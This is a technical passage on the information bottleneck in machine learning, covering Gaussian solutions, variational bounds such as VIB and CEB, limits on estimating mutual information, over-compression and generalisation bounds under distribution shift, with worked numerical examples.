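*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solved the case in which X and Y are jointly Gaussian. In that case, the best representation has the linear form Z = AX + N used earlier, with unit noise, so the search over all encoders becomes a search over matrices A.

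The rows of A are multiples of the left eigenvectors of Σ_x|y Σ_x⁻¹, where Σ_x is the covariance of the input and Σ_x|y is the covariance that remains once the label is known. Each eigenvalue λ is the share of the variance in that direction that the label leaves unexplained, so it is 1 for a direction unrelated to the label and close to 0 for a very informative one. The encoder gives a direction v the squared weight

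a² = (1 − λ − β)/(βλr) if β is less than 1 − λ, and 0 otherwise

where r is the variance of the input along v. Chechik and colleagues attach β to the prediction term, so their thresholds are the reciprocals, 1/(1 − λ).

As β falls, directions enter the representation one at a time, starting with the most informative. Each starts with a weight of zero, so A changes continuously even though the number of dimensions jumps. These are the same directions as in *canonical correlation analysis*, a much older method for finding the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The bottleneck also determines how many directions to keep and how much noise to leave in each.

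For a single input and a single label, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, λ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. As before, I(X;Z) is ½ ln(1 + a²), and the other term is

I(Z;Y) = ½ ln[(1 + a²)/(1 + 0.36a²)]

At a² = 0, the derivative of the objective with respect to a² is ½(β − 0.64). Letting a little of the signal through therefore helps only if β is below 0.64. At β = 0.5 the derivative is zero when a² = 0.14/0.18 = 0.778, which is the encoder in the earlier Gaussian example of a shift. In nats:

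| β | a² | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.185 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.288 | 0.164 |
| 0.3 | 3.15 | 0.711 | 0.332 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 1.386 | 0.458 |

The input contains 0.511 nats about the label, so β = 0.5 already gives up about two-thirds of it.

The threshold here is the squared correlation between input and label. The background bit in the toy example has the same threshold because its correlation with the animal is also 0.8 if we code both as ±1. As in the exclusive-or example, the threshold can favour a spurious feature. Suppose the label has two independent parts, and a stable feature predicts one with correlation 0.8 while a spurious feature predicts the other with correlation 0.9. For any β between 0.64 and 0.81, the optimal encoder keeps the spurious feature and drops the stable one.

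*Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2023) gives an exact solution for a wider family of objectives, which replace mutual information with measures based on the Rényi and Jeffreys divergences. The solution still requires Gaussian data.

### What a neural encoder leaves unknown

For an encoder that outputs a distribution p(z|x), the two terms of the objective are

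I(X;Z) = E[ln p(z|x) − ln p(z)]

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[ln p(y|z)]

The network supplies p(z|x), and the label frequencies give a good estimate of H(Y), but the objective also depends on p(z) and p(y|z), which usually cannot be computed exactly. Computing p(z) = ∫p(x)p(z|x)dx requires averaging the encoder over the distribution of all possible inputs, which nobody knows for photographs. Computing p(y|z) = ∫p(y|x)p(x|z)dx requires the true probability of every label for every input, which is what a classifier is trained to estimate. Variational methods replace both with learned or chosen distributions.

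Distribution shift adds a third unknown, the distribution q of future inputs. The stability bounds for shifted inputs contain averages over q, and ordinary training provides no samples from it.

An obvious response is to treat the N training examples as if they were the whole distribution. Then p(z) becomes

p̂(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ p(z|xᵢ)

which is a mixture with one component per training example. If the encoder adds Gaussian noise, each component is a Gaussian and has a simple entropy. The entropy of the mixture is

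−∫ p̂(z) ln[(1/N) Σⱼ p(z|xⱼ)] dz

and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms, so there is no closed form even for two examples. With two unit-variance Gaussians centred on −1 and 1, numerical integration gives I(X;Z) = 0.337 nats. The value tends to 0 as the centres merge and to ln 2 as they move apart, but there is no elementary formula for what happens in between.

One can approximate the integral by sampling a z for each training example and evaluating all N components at that point. With 50,000 images, a single estimate takes 2.5 billion density evaluations, and it goes out of date when the next training step changes the encoder.

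### Networks without noise

Most networks have deterministic encoders. For these, we often know the value of the objective, but it is useless for training.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights under fairly mild conditions. The input distribution must have a continuous part, and the activation function must be smooth with a strictly positive slope, such as tanh or the sigmoid. Leaky ReLU also qualifies because it has a small positive slope for negative inputs. Ordinary ReLU can map a whole region to one point, so I(X;Z) may be finite.

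When I(X;Z) is calculated on a finite dataset, it is constant instead of infinite for almost all small changes to the weights. Suppose the training set has 50,000 different images and the network gives each one a different representation. Then I(X;Z) on the training set is ln 50,000 = 10.8 nats, whatever the weights are. It changes only when different images start or stop sharing a representation. The objective is therefore piecewise constant in the weights, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot improve it.

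Amjad and Geiger also give an example relevant to robustness. One class fills a thin strip along the horizontal axis from 0 to ½, and the other fills a thin strip along the vertical axis from ½ to 1. One network outputs the sum of the two coordinates, and another outputs only the vertical coordinate. Both essentially separate the classes and have the same value of the bottleneck objective. But the first network needs a decision threshold of about 0.5, so noise that moves an input in the vertical strip from a height of 0.5 to 0.4 changes its prediction. The second can use a threshold of 0.25, so the same noise doesn't change its prediction.

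Adding noise to Z makes I(X;Z) finite and restores a useful gradient. It also makes the prediction term favour representations whose classes are far enough apart to remain distinguishable despite the noise. Alternatively, the objective can be applied to the predicted class instead of the hidden layer, but this leaves little information to compress, since a prediction among K classes carries at most ln K nats. A third option is to replace mutual information with a better-behaved measure.

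Amjad and Geiger argue that the reported successes of bottleneck training come from these modifications, since the original objective could not have produced them in a deterministic network. I(X;Z) may contribute something once the network has noise, but a comparison against ordinary training does not isolate that contribution. A fair test would compare the same noisy network with and without the compression term. Amjad and Geiger also suggest that penalising the undesirable property directly, roughly as the Fisher penalty does for sensitivity, may work better than repairing the objective.

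### When the input determines the label

Noise does not solve a further problem, which arises when each input has exactly one correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, point out that most real classification datasets are like this, if only because each image occurs once and has one label. The data-processing inequality gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so for any β between 0 and 1

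−I(Z;Y) + βI(X;Z) ≥ −(1 − β)I(Z;Y) ≥ −(1 − β)H(Y)

An encoder that outputs the label, Z = Y, attains this minimum at every such β, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 does not change the optimal amount of compression. At β = 1, all compromises between outputting the label and outputting a constant are equally good.

The maximum I(Z;Y) for each I(X;Z) follows a straight line of slope 1 up to H(Y), then a flat line. Varying β between 0 and 1 finds only the corner where the two lines meet. This is why keeping only the shape was best for every β strictly between 0 and 1 in the earlier two-bit example of shape and background. If the background had matched the animal perfectly in training, keeping only the background would have scored equally well, and no choice of β could have separated the two. A little label noise does not help much. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that if the labels are within a small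 distance ε of being deterministic, the optimal solutions all stay within a distance of order −ε ln ε of the corner.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, using a network with a two-unit bottleneck that added Gaussian noise. At β = 0, the representation kept about 8 nats of information about the image. Any small positive β reduced this to H(Y), about 2.3 nats, and gathered each digit into its own compact cluster. At β ≈ 0.45, all the clusters collapsed into one. In theory, this collapse should happen at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation. They found no near-optimal solutions between these three regimes.

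Squaring the compression term fixes the tracing problem:

minimise −I(Z;Y) + βI(X;Z)²

On the straight part of the curve, both information terms equal some amount r, and −r + βr² is smallest at r = 1/(2β), so different values of β now select different amounts of compression. In the MNIST test, β = 0.05 gave ten clusters, 0.2 gave six, 0.5 gave three and 2 gave one.

It is unclear whether the extra solutions are useful. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared the third, while other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. An encoder that outputs the label with some probability and a constant otherwise does just as well on both terms. At the corner, the encoder has already discarded everything that does not help predict the training label, so further compression must remove information about the label. This limits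 the use of a higher β to gain robustness.

### How much information a sample can certify

Someone who wants to check how much information a trained network retains has to estimate it from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. They require the bound to be correct with probability at least 99% whatever the true distribution is. For N of at least 50, they prove that the returned value is, with probability at least 96%, no more than

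2 ln N + 5

With 50,000 samples, the most mutual information that can be certified is 26.6 nats, even if the true value is in the thousands. Doubling the sample adds only 1.4 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take more than 4 × 10²⁰ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) similarly states that the required sample size is exponential in the mutual information.

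The reason is that events too rare to appear in the sample can determine the answer. A simpler version of the theorem, for KL divergence, shows how. Suppose we know p exactly, have N samples from q, and want a lower bound on KL(p‖q). If we alter q so that one draw in N, on average, comes from p, the altered distribution gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the divergence from p to it is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, N samples from the altered distribution contain no draw from p and look exactly like samples from the original q. A procedure that is reliable for the altered distribution must therefore usually give a bound below ln N for the original one as well. For 50,000 samples, ln N is 10.8 nats.

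The limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution, so an estimator can still be accurate on particular data. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that subtracts one estimated entropy from another, though the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on the true value. For continuous variables, *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) argues that accurate estimation from samples is impossible in general without further assumptions.

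The theorem of McAllester and Stratos limits the lower bounds on mutual information that can be established from samples, but its effect depends on the term. With ten classes, I(Z;Y) cannot exceed 2.3 nats, well below the limit. The limit is much more likely to affect claims about how much of a high-dimensional image a network has kept. A compression penalty needs an *upper* bound on I(X;Z), which the theorem does not rule out.

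### A bottleneck based on synergy

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, respond to the infinite compression term by changing what the objective measures. Their objective uses *synergy*, the information that features provide together but not separately. For example, neither of two independent fair bits alone carries any information about their exclusive-or, but together they determine it. Despite the similar name, this proposal is unrelated to the Gaussian one of Ngampruetikorn and Schwab.

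For n input features, and with β on the compression term as before, the objective is

minimise −I(Ŷ;Y) + (β/2n) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)]

Ŷ is the network's output, Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q is a variable drawn from a distribution of outputs and labels, reweighted towards pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. If the network predicts perfectly, Westphal and colleagues take Q to be the label. The penalty is then zero when the label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, and 0.347β when the label equals the first bit. The ordinary bottleneck has a penalty of 0.693β in both cases if Z is the label.

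Westphal and colleagues prove that, assuming perfect training accuracy, the new objective is a lower bound on the old one when both are written as quantities to minimise. An upper bound would be more useful, because a small value of the new objective does not guarantee a small value of the old one.

Westphal and colleagues used the objective to describe training in their experiments. They trained networks with ordinary losses and tracked the two information terms, which they estimated by dividing values into bins. The new compression term fell during training with all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, while the standard I(X;Z) fell only with tanh. In image classifiers of 20 to 110 layers, the new term again showed compression and the standard one showed little or none. When they trained networks on attacked MNIST digits, the new term stayed high if the attack could change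 each pixel by its whole range and fell quickly if training went well, whereas the standard term hardly differed between attack strengths.

Some of these patterns depend on the estimator. Kernel density estimation, which smooths the data instead of binning them, reproduced the compression across activation functions. For the image classifiers, neither this method nor a third based on Gaussian copulas gave an interpretable pattern. The binned estimates for images also look fragile. The full calculation needs 2n + 1 estimates of mutual information, or 6,145 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so Westphal and colleagues first reduced each image to 50 components. They then used 5,000 images and 30 bins. If each component has 30 bins, 49 components define about 10⁷² cells, and nearly every image probably falls in its own cell. In that case the estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) equals the entropy of the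 binned Q, whichever component they leave out.

The evidence on generalisation comes from a separate experiment with classifiers of eight depths on CIFAR-10. It measured synergy, meaning how far a network's outputs depended on the interaction between an image and the random crops and flips applied to it in training. Networks with more synergy had smaller gaps between training and test performance (correlation −0.79). Depth varied along with synergy, so it may account for some of the relationship. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the experiment did not involve a distribution shift.

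## Trainable bounds used in place of the exact objective

The bottleneck objective contains two distributions, p(y|z) and p(z), that cannot be computed for a neural encoder. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (VIB; Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces both with distributions that are easy to compute. A second network, the classifier c(y|z), replaces p(y|z), and a *reference distribution* r(z), usually a standard normal, replaces p(z). The resulting loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the exact objective.

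### Deriving the VIB loss

The prediction term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[ln p(y|z)]. Adding and subtracting ln c(y|z) gives

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[ln c(y|z)] + E[ln(p(y|z)/c(y|z))]

For any given z, the last term averages to KL(p(y|z)‖c(y|z)), which cannot be negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ln c(y|z)]

The gap equals the average of KL(p(y|z)‖c(y|z)) over z, and it is zero if the classifier outputs the true label probabilities for every z. Since H(Y) does not depend on the network, raising this bound means lowering the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, −E[ln c(y|z)].

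The same trick with r(z) gives an upper bound on the compression term:

I(X;Z) = E[ln(p(z|x)/r(z))] − E[ln(p(z)/r(z))]

I(X;Z) = E[KL(p(z|x)‖r)] − KL(p_Z‖r) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x)‖r)]

Here the gap is KL(p_Z‖r), the divergence of the encoder's overall output distribution from the reference. Combining the two bounds gives the loss

L = E[−ln c(y|z)] + β·E[KL(p(z|x)‖r)]

and its exact relation to the original objective:

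−I(Z;Y) + βI(X;Z) = L − H(Y) − E[KL(p(y|z)‖c(y|z))] − β·KL(p_Z‖r)

L can fall while both information terms stay the same, because the classifier or the reference distribution r fits better. L also penalises any encoder whose outputs are not distributed like r, but this mismatch does not affect the exact objective.

### One training step

Suppose Z has one unit, the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and r is a standard normal. The penalty for one input is then

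KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 it is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats. With several independent units, the penalties add up. A training step on one picture of a cow, with β = 0.1, could go like this:

1. The encoder reads the picture and outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5.
2. The program draws a number ε from a standard normal, say 0.4, and sets z = μ + σε = 1.2.
3. The classifier gives "cow" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2z)) = 0.917, for a cross-entropy of 0.087.
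4. The total loss is 0.087 + 0.1 × 0.818 = 0.169.
5. The derivative of the loss is −0.166 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.066 with respect to μ, and 0.4 × (−0.166) + 0.1 × (−1.5) = −0.217 with respect to σ.

Gradient descent therefore moves the mean further from zero, because the gain in classification outweighs the penalty, and increases the noise towards the reference value of 1. At β = 0.2, the mean would shrink instead. The chain rule uses these derivatives to give the gradients for the encoder's weights, which are updated in the same step as the classifier's weights.

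The second step makes this possible by drawing ε from a distribution that does not depend on the weights, so that z is a differentiable function of them. If the program drew z directly from p(z|x), z would have no derivative with respect to μ or σ. With ε drawn separately, a single draw per picture gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

Alemi and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST with 256 units in Z. At β = 0.001 it misclassified 1.13% of test digits, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The compression penalty in the best runs was between about 7 and 70 nats, although identifying a digit takes only 2.3 nats.

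The error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where Z no longer contained enough information to tell ten digits apart. In theory, compression should not remove label information from data like these until β reaches 1. The Gaussian reference does not obviously explain the difference, because in the one-unit example the VIB loss also favours some separation between the classes at any β below 1. Optimisation difficulties probably contribute. With only two units and a more flexible Gaussian, predictions were still good at β = 0.1, so a value of β that suits one network may be far too high for another.

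### Conditioning on the label

The VIB penalty does not distinguish information about the label from other information. Suppose the encoder sends every picture of a cow to a Gaussian centred on 1 and every picture of a camel to one centred on −1, both with σ = 0.5. The penalty is 0.818 nats for each picture, although Z carries nothing except the animal. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises only the information about the input that remains once the label is known, I(X;Z|Y). His objective, CEB, is

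minimise I(X;Z|Y) − γI(Z;Y)

Because Z depends on Y only through X, the chain rule gives I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). Substituting this and dividing by 1 + γ turns the objective into

minimise −I(Z;Y) + βI(X;Z), with β = 1/(1 + γ)

The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) objective is equivalent to the ordinary information bottleneck objective, so optimising either one exactly would select the same encoders. Any difference in practice comes from the bounds and the training.

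For the CEB bound, write I(X;Z|Y) = E[ln p(z|x) − ln p(z|y)] and replace the unknown p(z|y) with a learned distribution b(z|y), which has its own parameters for each class:

I(X;Z|Y) = E[KL(p(z|x)‖b(z|y))] − E[KL(p(z|y)‖b(z|y))]

The last term is the gap, and dropping it leaves an upper bound. With the same classifier bound as VIB, the trainable loss is

L_CEB = (1 − β)·E[−ln c(y|z)] + β·E[KL(p(z|x)‖b(z|y))]

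In the example, b(z|cow) can be the Gaussian centred on 1 with σ = 0.5, which makes the penalty zero. The classes can then move as far apart as the classifier needs without increasing it. The encoder might also record the background, with equal numbers of cows on grass centred on 1.5 and cows on sand centred on 0.5, and camels arranged the same way around −1. The true I(X;Z|Y) then rises from 0 to 0.337 nats. The CEB penalty with the best Gaussian for each class rises from 0 to 0.347, and the VIB penalty rises from 0.818 to 0.943. The background therefore accounts for all of the CEB penalty but only a small part of the VIB penalty.

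Fischer also values CEB because its penalty has a known target value of zero. The target representation satisfies I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so it keeps everything about the label and nothing else. I(X;Z|Y) is then zero, so the penalty indicates how much excess information remains, provided the classifier is close to optimal. The VIB penalty does not indicate this. The target is generally attainable only if each input has one correct label, in which case Fischer recommends γ = 1, or β = 0.5. Computing the penalty during training requires the label, but the encoder and classifier do not need it at test time.

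Conditioning on the label does not help with shortcuts that predict the label well. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the stable feature has an excess of 0.693 − 0.131 = 0.562 nats and the spurious bit only 0.693 − 0.368 = 0.325, so CEB also selects the spurious bit. If the background matched the animal in every training picture, it would not vary within a class and the penalty on it would be zero. Fischer presents the link between his target and adversarial robustness as a hypothesis to test.

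### Other substitutes for I(X;Z)

#### Pairwise distances

*Nonlinear IB* keeps the same classifier bound but needs no reference distribution. It treats the N training examples as the whole input distribution, so p(z) becomes the mixture described earlier, with one component per example. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, bound the entropy of such a mixture using the distances between pairs of components. For the mutual information this gives

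I(X;Z) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ ln[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−KL(p(z|xᵢ)‖p(z|xⱼ)))]

The KL divergence between two Gaussian components has a simple formula. Replacing the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫√(p(z|xᵢ)p(z|xⱼ))dz, turns the upper bound into a lower bound. The two bounds agree when the components form tight groups that are far apart, and they are loosest when components partly overlap. Neither can be off by more than ln N.

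The upper bound applies to the information within the sample. In training, *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* computes it on mini-batches, and the value from a batch of n examples cannot exceed ln n. For n = 128 the limit is 4.85 nats, even if the encoder gives each of 50,000 training images its own clearly separate representation and so keeps 10.8 nats. The batch value is therefore not a reliable upper bound on I(X;Z) for the training set, let alone for all possible images. The method uses larger batches for this term than for the classification loss. The amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size, compared with linear growth for VIB.

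#### Variance

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. If an encoder adds independent Gaussian noise of variance s to each coordinate of Z, then I(X;Z) is the entropy of Z minus that of the noise, and therefore

I(X;Z) ≤ Σⱼ ½ ln(Var(Zⱼ)/s)

Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, use this property to justify penalising the variance or size of Z, which takes very little computation. Ahuja and colleagues combine a variance penalty with IRM. The upper bound is exact when the coordinates of Z are independent Gaussians. It is loose when they are correlated or when Z forms separate clusters, as it usually does in a good classifier.

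The variance bound on I(X;Z) also depends on the noise having a fixed size. In a network without noise, shrinking the features lowers their variance but removes no information, and later layers can scale them up again, as with ITSA's feature penalty. The variance is still a usable penalty there, but it does not bound I(X;Z).

For the encoder that sends cows and camels to opposite sides of zero with σ = 0.5, the bounds compare as follows, in nats:

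| | Centres at ±1 | Centres at ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| True I(X;Z) | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| VIB penalty, standard normal reference | 0.818 | 50.3 |
| Variance bound | 0.805 | 3.00 |
| Pairwise upper bound (KL) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Pairwise lower bound (Bhattacharyya) | 0.566 | 0.693 |

The variance bound here equals the VIB penalty with the best-fitting Gaussian as the reference. The pairwise upper bound is the tightest of the three upper bounds, but it hardly changes between the two columns. Its gradient is close to zero once clusters are a few standard deviations apart, so it does not pull them together. The VIB penalty pulls distant clusters together very strongly, although their separation accounts for at most ln 2 nats of information.

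#### Kernel dependence

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) lists another option, replacing I(X;Z) with a different measure of dependence such as the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC)*. HSIC uses two *kernels*, one that scores how similar two inputs are and one that does the same for two representations. It is large if similar inputs tend to have similar representations, and with suitable kernels it is zero only if X and Z are independent. The HSIC bottleneck minimises HSIC between X and Z while maximising it between Z and Y. It needs only samples, so it works in networks without noise, where I(X;Z) is infinite.

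The value of HSIC depends on the kernels and is not in nats. For the encoder with centres at ±1, I(X;Z) is 0.633 nats whichever kernels are used. If the input kernel is 1 for two inputs that show the same animal and 0 otherwise, and the representation kernel is Gaussian, HSIC is 0.150 when the Gaussian has width 1 and 0.005 when it has width 10.

Compression calls for an upper bound on I(X;Z), but HSIC gives a lower bound. If neither kernel exceeds 1, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the distance between two distributions by their KL divergence, gives HSIC/2 ≤ I(X;Z), a bound that is very loose for wide kernels. A small HSIC does not show that the encoder has discarded much information about X.

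### What a low loss leaves open

Like I(X;Z), all these penalties are averages over training inputs and do not constrain the encoder elsewhere. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean x/2 and standard deviation 1. The average VIB penalty is 0.042 nats, so I(X;Z) is at most 0.042 nats. But at x = 100, far outside the training range, the mean is 50 and the penalty is 1,250 nats.

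Someone who has unlabelled inputs from the shifted distribution q can do better, because the earlier convexity bound also holds with r in place of p_Z:

KL(q_Z‖r) ≤ E_q[KL(p(z|x)‖r)]

and the right-hand side is easy to estimate from those inputs. A low value means that the representations are still distributed roughly like the reference. As with the earlier background-only encoder, it does not show that the classifier is still right about them.

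Alemi and colleagues found that, even without a distribution shift, lowering β increased the information about the label on the training set but not necessarily on the test set. Kolchinsky and colleagues list several reasons why nonlinear IB may miss the best encoder: the objective is not convex, the estimate of I(X;Z) has errors, the encoder and classifier come from limited families, and stochastic gradient descent is noisy. Most of these reasons also apply to the other methods.

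### Over-compression

A bottleneck can also discard information that would have been useful later. The exact objective causes some of this, because it does not reward keeping a feature that only repeats what other features provide about the training label. Approximations and optimisation can make the network lose more information. Ji, Néhale-Ezzine and Korablyov (2021), in *Properties of Minimizing Entropy*, prove that gradient descent on the entropy of a discrete variable always makes its rarest state rarer, until only one state remains. Their result leaves out the prediction term, but it suggests that a strong penalty is most likely to remove rare features.

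#### The case for redundant features

*Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow* makes an early version of the argument that when images in a class share several correlated features, a network may learn only some of them, which does no harm until the test data depend on the others. Xie and Li (2024), in *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features*, give an example with six training rows. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 for every "true" row and 3 for every "false" one, so it determines the label. The variables x₃ and x₄ predict the label less well and add nothing once the sum is known, so a bottleneck drops them. In a test row, the sum is 4, which never occurred in training, so it no longer helps predict the label, but x₃ and x₄ both indicate "true".

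This works because the main feature moved outside its training support and the redundant ones did not. But in the earlier example of shape and background, the background is redundant given the shape, and keeping it exposes the classifier to the shift. Whether a redundant feature helps depends on which features stay reliable, and training data from a single source is not enough to determine that.

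Xie and Li's method, InfoR-LSF, first trains a representation with the VIB loss. It then masks the 5% of image patches or words to which the loss is most sensitive. Finally, it trains a second representation alongside the first, penalising any information the second keeps from the original input that is not in the masked one. The penalty is an upper bound on that information, computed as the KL divergence between the second encoder's outputs for the two inputs. The model averages the predictions from both representations.

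With 50 labelled film reviews from IMDB, the language model BERT reached 66.6% accuracy, BERT with a VIB penalty 68.9% and InfoR-LSF 75.5%. The ablations only partly support the case against compression. InfoR-LSF's accuracy fell to 71.3% without the VIB penalties, but only to 73.6% without the penalty that separates the two representations. On small samples of CIFAR-10, removing compression made little difference.

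To measure out-of-domain performance, Xie and Li trained on Yelp reviews, froze the encoder and tested it on seven other sentiment tasks. InfoR-LSF performed best on all seven. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, it scored 88.2%, against 86.5% for plain BERT and 83.9% with VIB, so compression alone reduced accuracy there. But each test used a new linear classifier trained on 1,000 labelled examples from the target task, so the results show that the richer representation contains more features that a new classifier can use, not that the original classifier would have stayed accurate under the shift.

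*Structured IB* (2025) takes a similar approach, using auxiliary encoders to extract informative features that the main encoder misses. It reports more accurate predictions than with the standard objective.

#### Adversarial information separation

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, argue that VIB suppresses weak but useful features along with noise because it applies the same compression pressure to all information. Their method, AdverISF, separates information into two representations. A task encoder, trained with the VIB loss, produces z_task. A second encoder takes the input and z_task and produces z_noise with almost no compression.

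A third network, the critic, receives pairs of z_task and z_noise. Some pairs come from the same input, and others combine a z_task with the z_noise of a different input in the batch. The critic learns to score the two kinds differently, and the encoders learn to make the scores equal. If the encoders succeed completely, z_task and z_noise are independent.

An encoder could achieve this trivially by filling z_noise with random numbers. To prevent that, AdverISF also trains a predictor on z_task and z_noise together, which trains the encoder to keep in z_noise any label information that z_task has missed. A second layer then extracts another task representation from z_noise. The final prediction combines the task representations from both layers.

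However, independence does not make a feature stable. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that z_noise picks up spurious correlations as well as weak useful features. The second layer selects whatever in z_noise predicts the training label, so it can recover a shortcut as easily as a real cause.

Their tests mostly concern small datasets. One task is predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. Another uses 60 cement formulations for training and validation, and 9 from a later batch of experiments for testing. The scores are R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, which is negative if they are worse than always guessing the mean:

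| Method | Concrete, 30 samples | Concrete, 100 | Concrete, 500 | Cement, validation | Cement, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.207 | 0.649 | 0.886 | 0.061 | −1.559 |
| VIB | 0.270 | 0.641 | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.617 |
| InfoR-LSF | 0.269 | 0.658 | 0.882 | 0.830 | 0.795 |
| AdverISF, layers trained together | 0.496 | 0.674 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| AdverISF, layers trained in turn | 0.526 | 0.669 | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.882 |

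The gain with 30 samples of concrete was large and persisted across ten random seeds, but it almost disappeared at 100 samples. At 500, both versions of AdverISF did worse than an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, AdverISF scored higher than InfoR-LSF with 100 training images (28.0% against 26.2%) but lower with 1,000 (51.9% against 54.2%). The method therefore looks more like a strong regulariser for very small samples than a general solution to over-compression.

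The cement test is the closest to a real distribution shift, because the test formulations were new and came from separate experiments. But nine points are too few to rank methods with such close scores, and InfoR-LSF and VIB were both slightly ahead of AdverISF on the validation data. Ning and colleagues also say their method withstands a shift in the noise distribution on synthetic data, but their description of how they generated the data includes no such shift.

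In the ablations, removing the second layer caused the largest drop in performance, while removing the critic mainly made results vary more between runs when data were scarce. In the sensitivity analysis, performance fell sharply once the weight on the critic's loss exceeded 1. Ning and colleagues recommend a weight of at most 0.1, yet their main experiments used 1.0 or 1.3.

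## Bounds on error under a shifted distribution

Predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data takes more than a low bottleneck loss. Learning theory can relate the two when the new data come from the training distribution. Under a shift, the bounds also depend on quantities that describe how the test data differ, and these cannot be estimated from training data alone.

### The guarantee without a shift

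Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, bound the *generalisation gap*, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the n training examples. If the encoder does not depend on those training examples, then with high probability

gap ≤ G₃√[(I(X;Z|Y) + G₂)/n] + G₁/√n

where G₁, G₂ and G₃ grow at most as powers of ln n. I(X;Z|Y) is the excess information that Fischer's objective penalises. Having four times as many examples roughly halves the bound. Cutting the excess information to a quarter has a similar effect, provided it is the largest term.

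A bound conjectured in 2019 grows much faster with the information retained, because it contains e^I(X;Z) where the new bound has I(X;Z|Y). Suppose a network with ten equally common classes keeps 10 nats of information about each input, 2.3 of which identify the label, and trains on 50,000 examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the conjectured bound is about 0.47. The main term of the new bound is √(7.7/50,000), or 0.012, before constants are included.

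In ordinary training, however, the encoder does depend on the training examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a low I(X;Z) cannot rule out overfitting in that case. For example, an encoder could output the correct label for every training picture and "cow" for every other picture. Its output is a single bit, so I(X;Z) is at most 0.693 nats, but it makes no training errors and misses nearly every camel in new pictures. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add the information that the learned encoder φ carries about the training set S, so the main term becomes

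√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + constant)/n]

For the encoder that memorises labels, I(φ;S) grows in proportion to n, so adding data does not shrink the bound. The "constant" also rises with the entropy of any noise in the encoder, so adding noise to compress Z lowers one part of the bound but raises another.

This theorem does not cover distribution shift, because it assumes that the training examples and the new examples come from the same distribution, and I(X;Z|Y) is also computed on that distribution. For example, the earlier encoder that keeps only the background of the two-bit pictures has a gap close to zero, but the shift raises its error rate from 10% to 50%.

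One simple extension multiplies the error by a density ratio. If no combination of input and label becomes more than C times as common after the shift, the error rate can grow at most C-fold. When pictures whose background contradicts the animal rise from 10% to 50% of the data, C is 5, so the original error rate of 10% can rise to at most 50%, and it does reach 50%. But C can be infinite, like the density ratio in the stability bounds, and calculating it requires knowing the test distribution.

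### Why a perfect fit to the training data can be wrong

Let T again record whether an example comes from the training or the test data, so that I(Y;T|X) is the concept shift. Federici and colleagues measure a model's error on each dataset as the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the model's probabilities, so unavoidable label noise does not count as error. They prove that for every model

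train error + test error ≥ I(Y;T|X)/(1 − α)

where α is the smaller of the two datasets' shares of the combined data.

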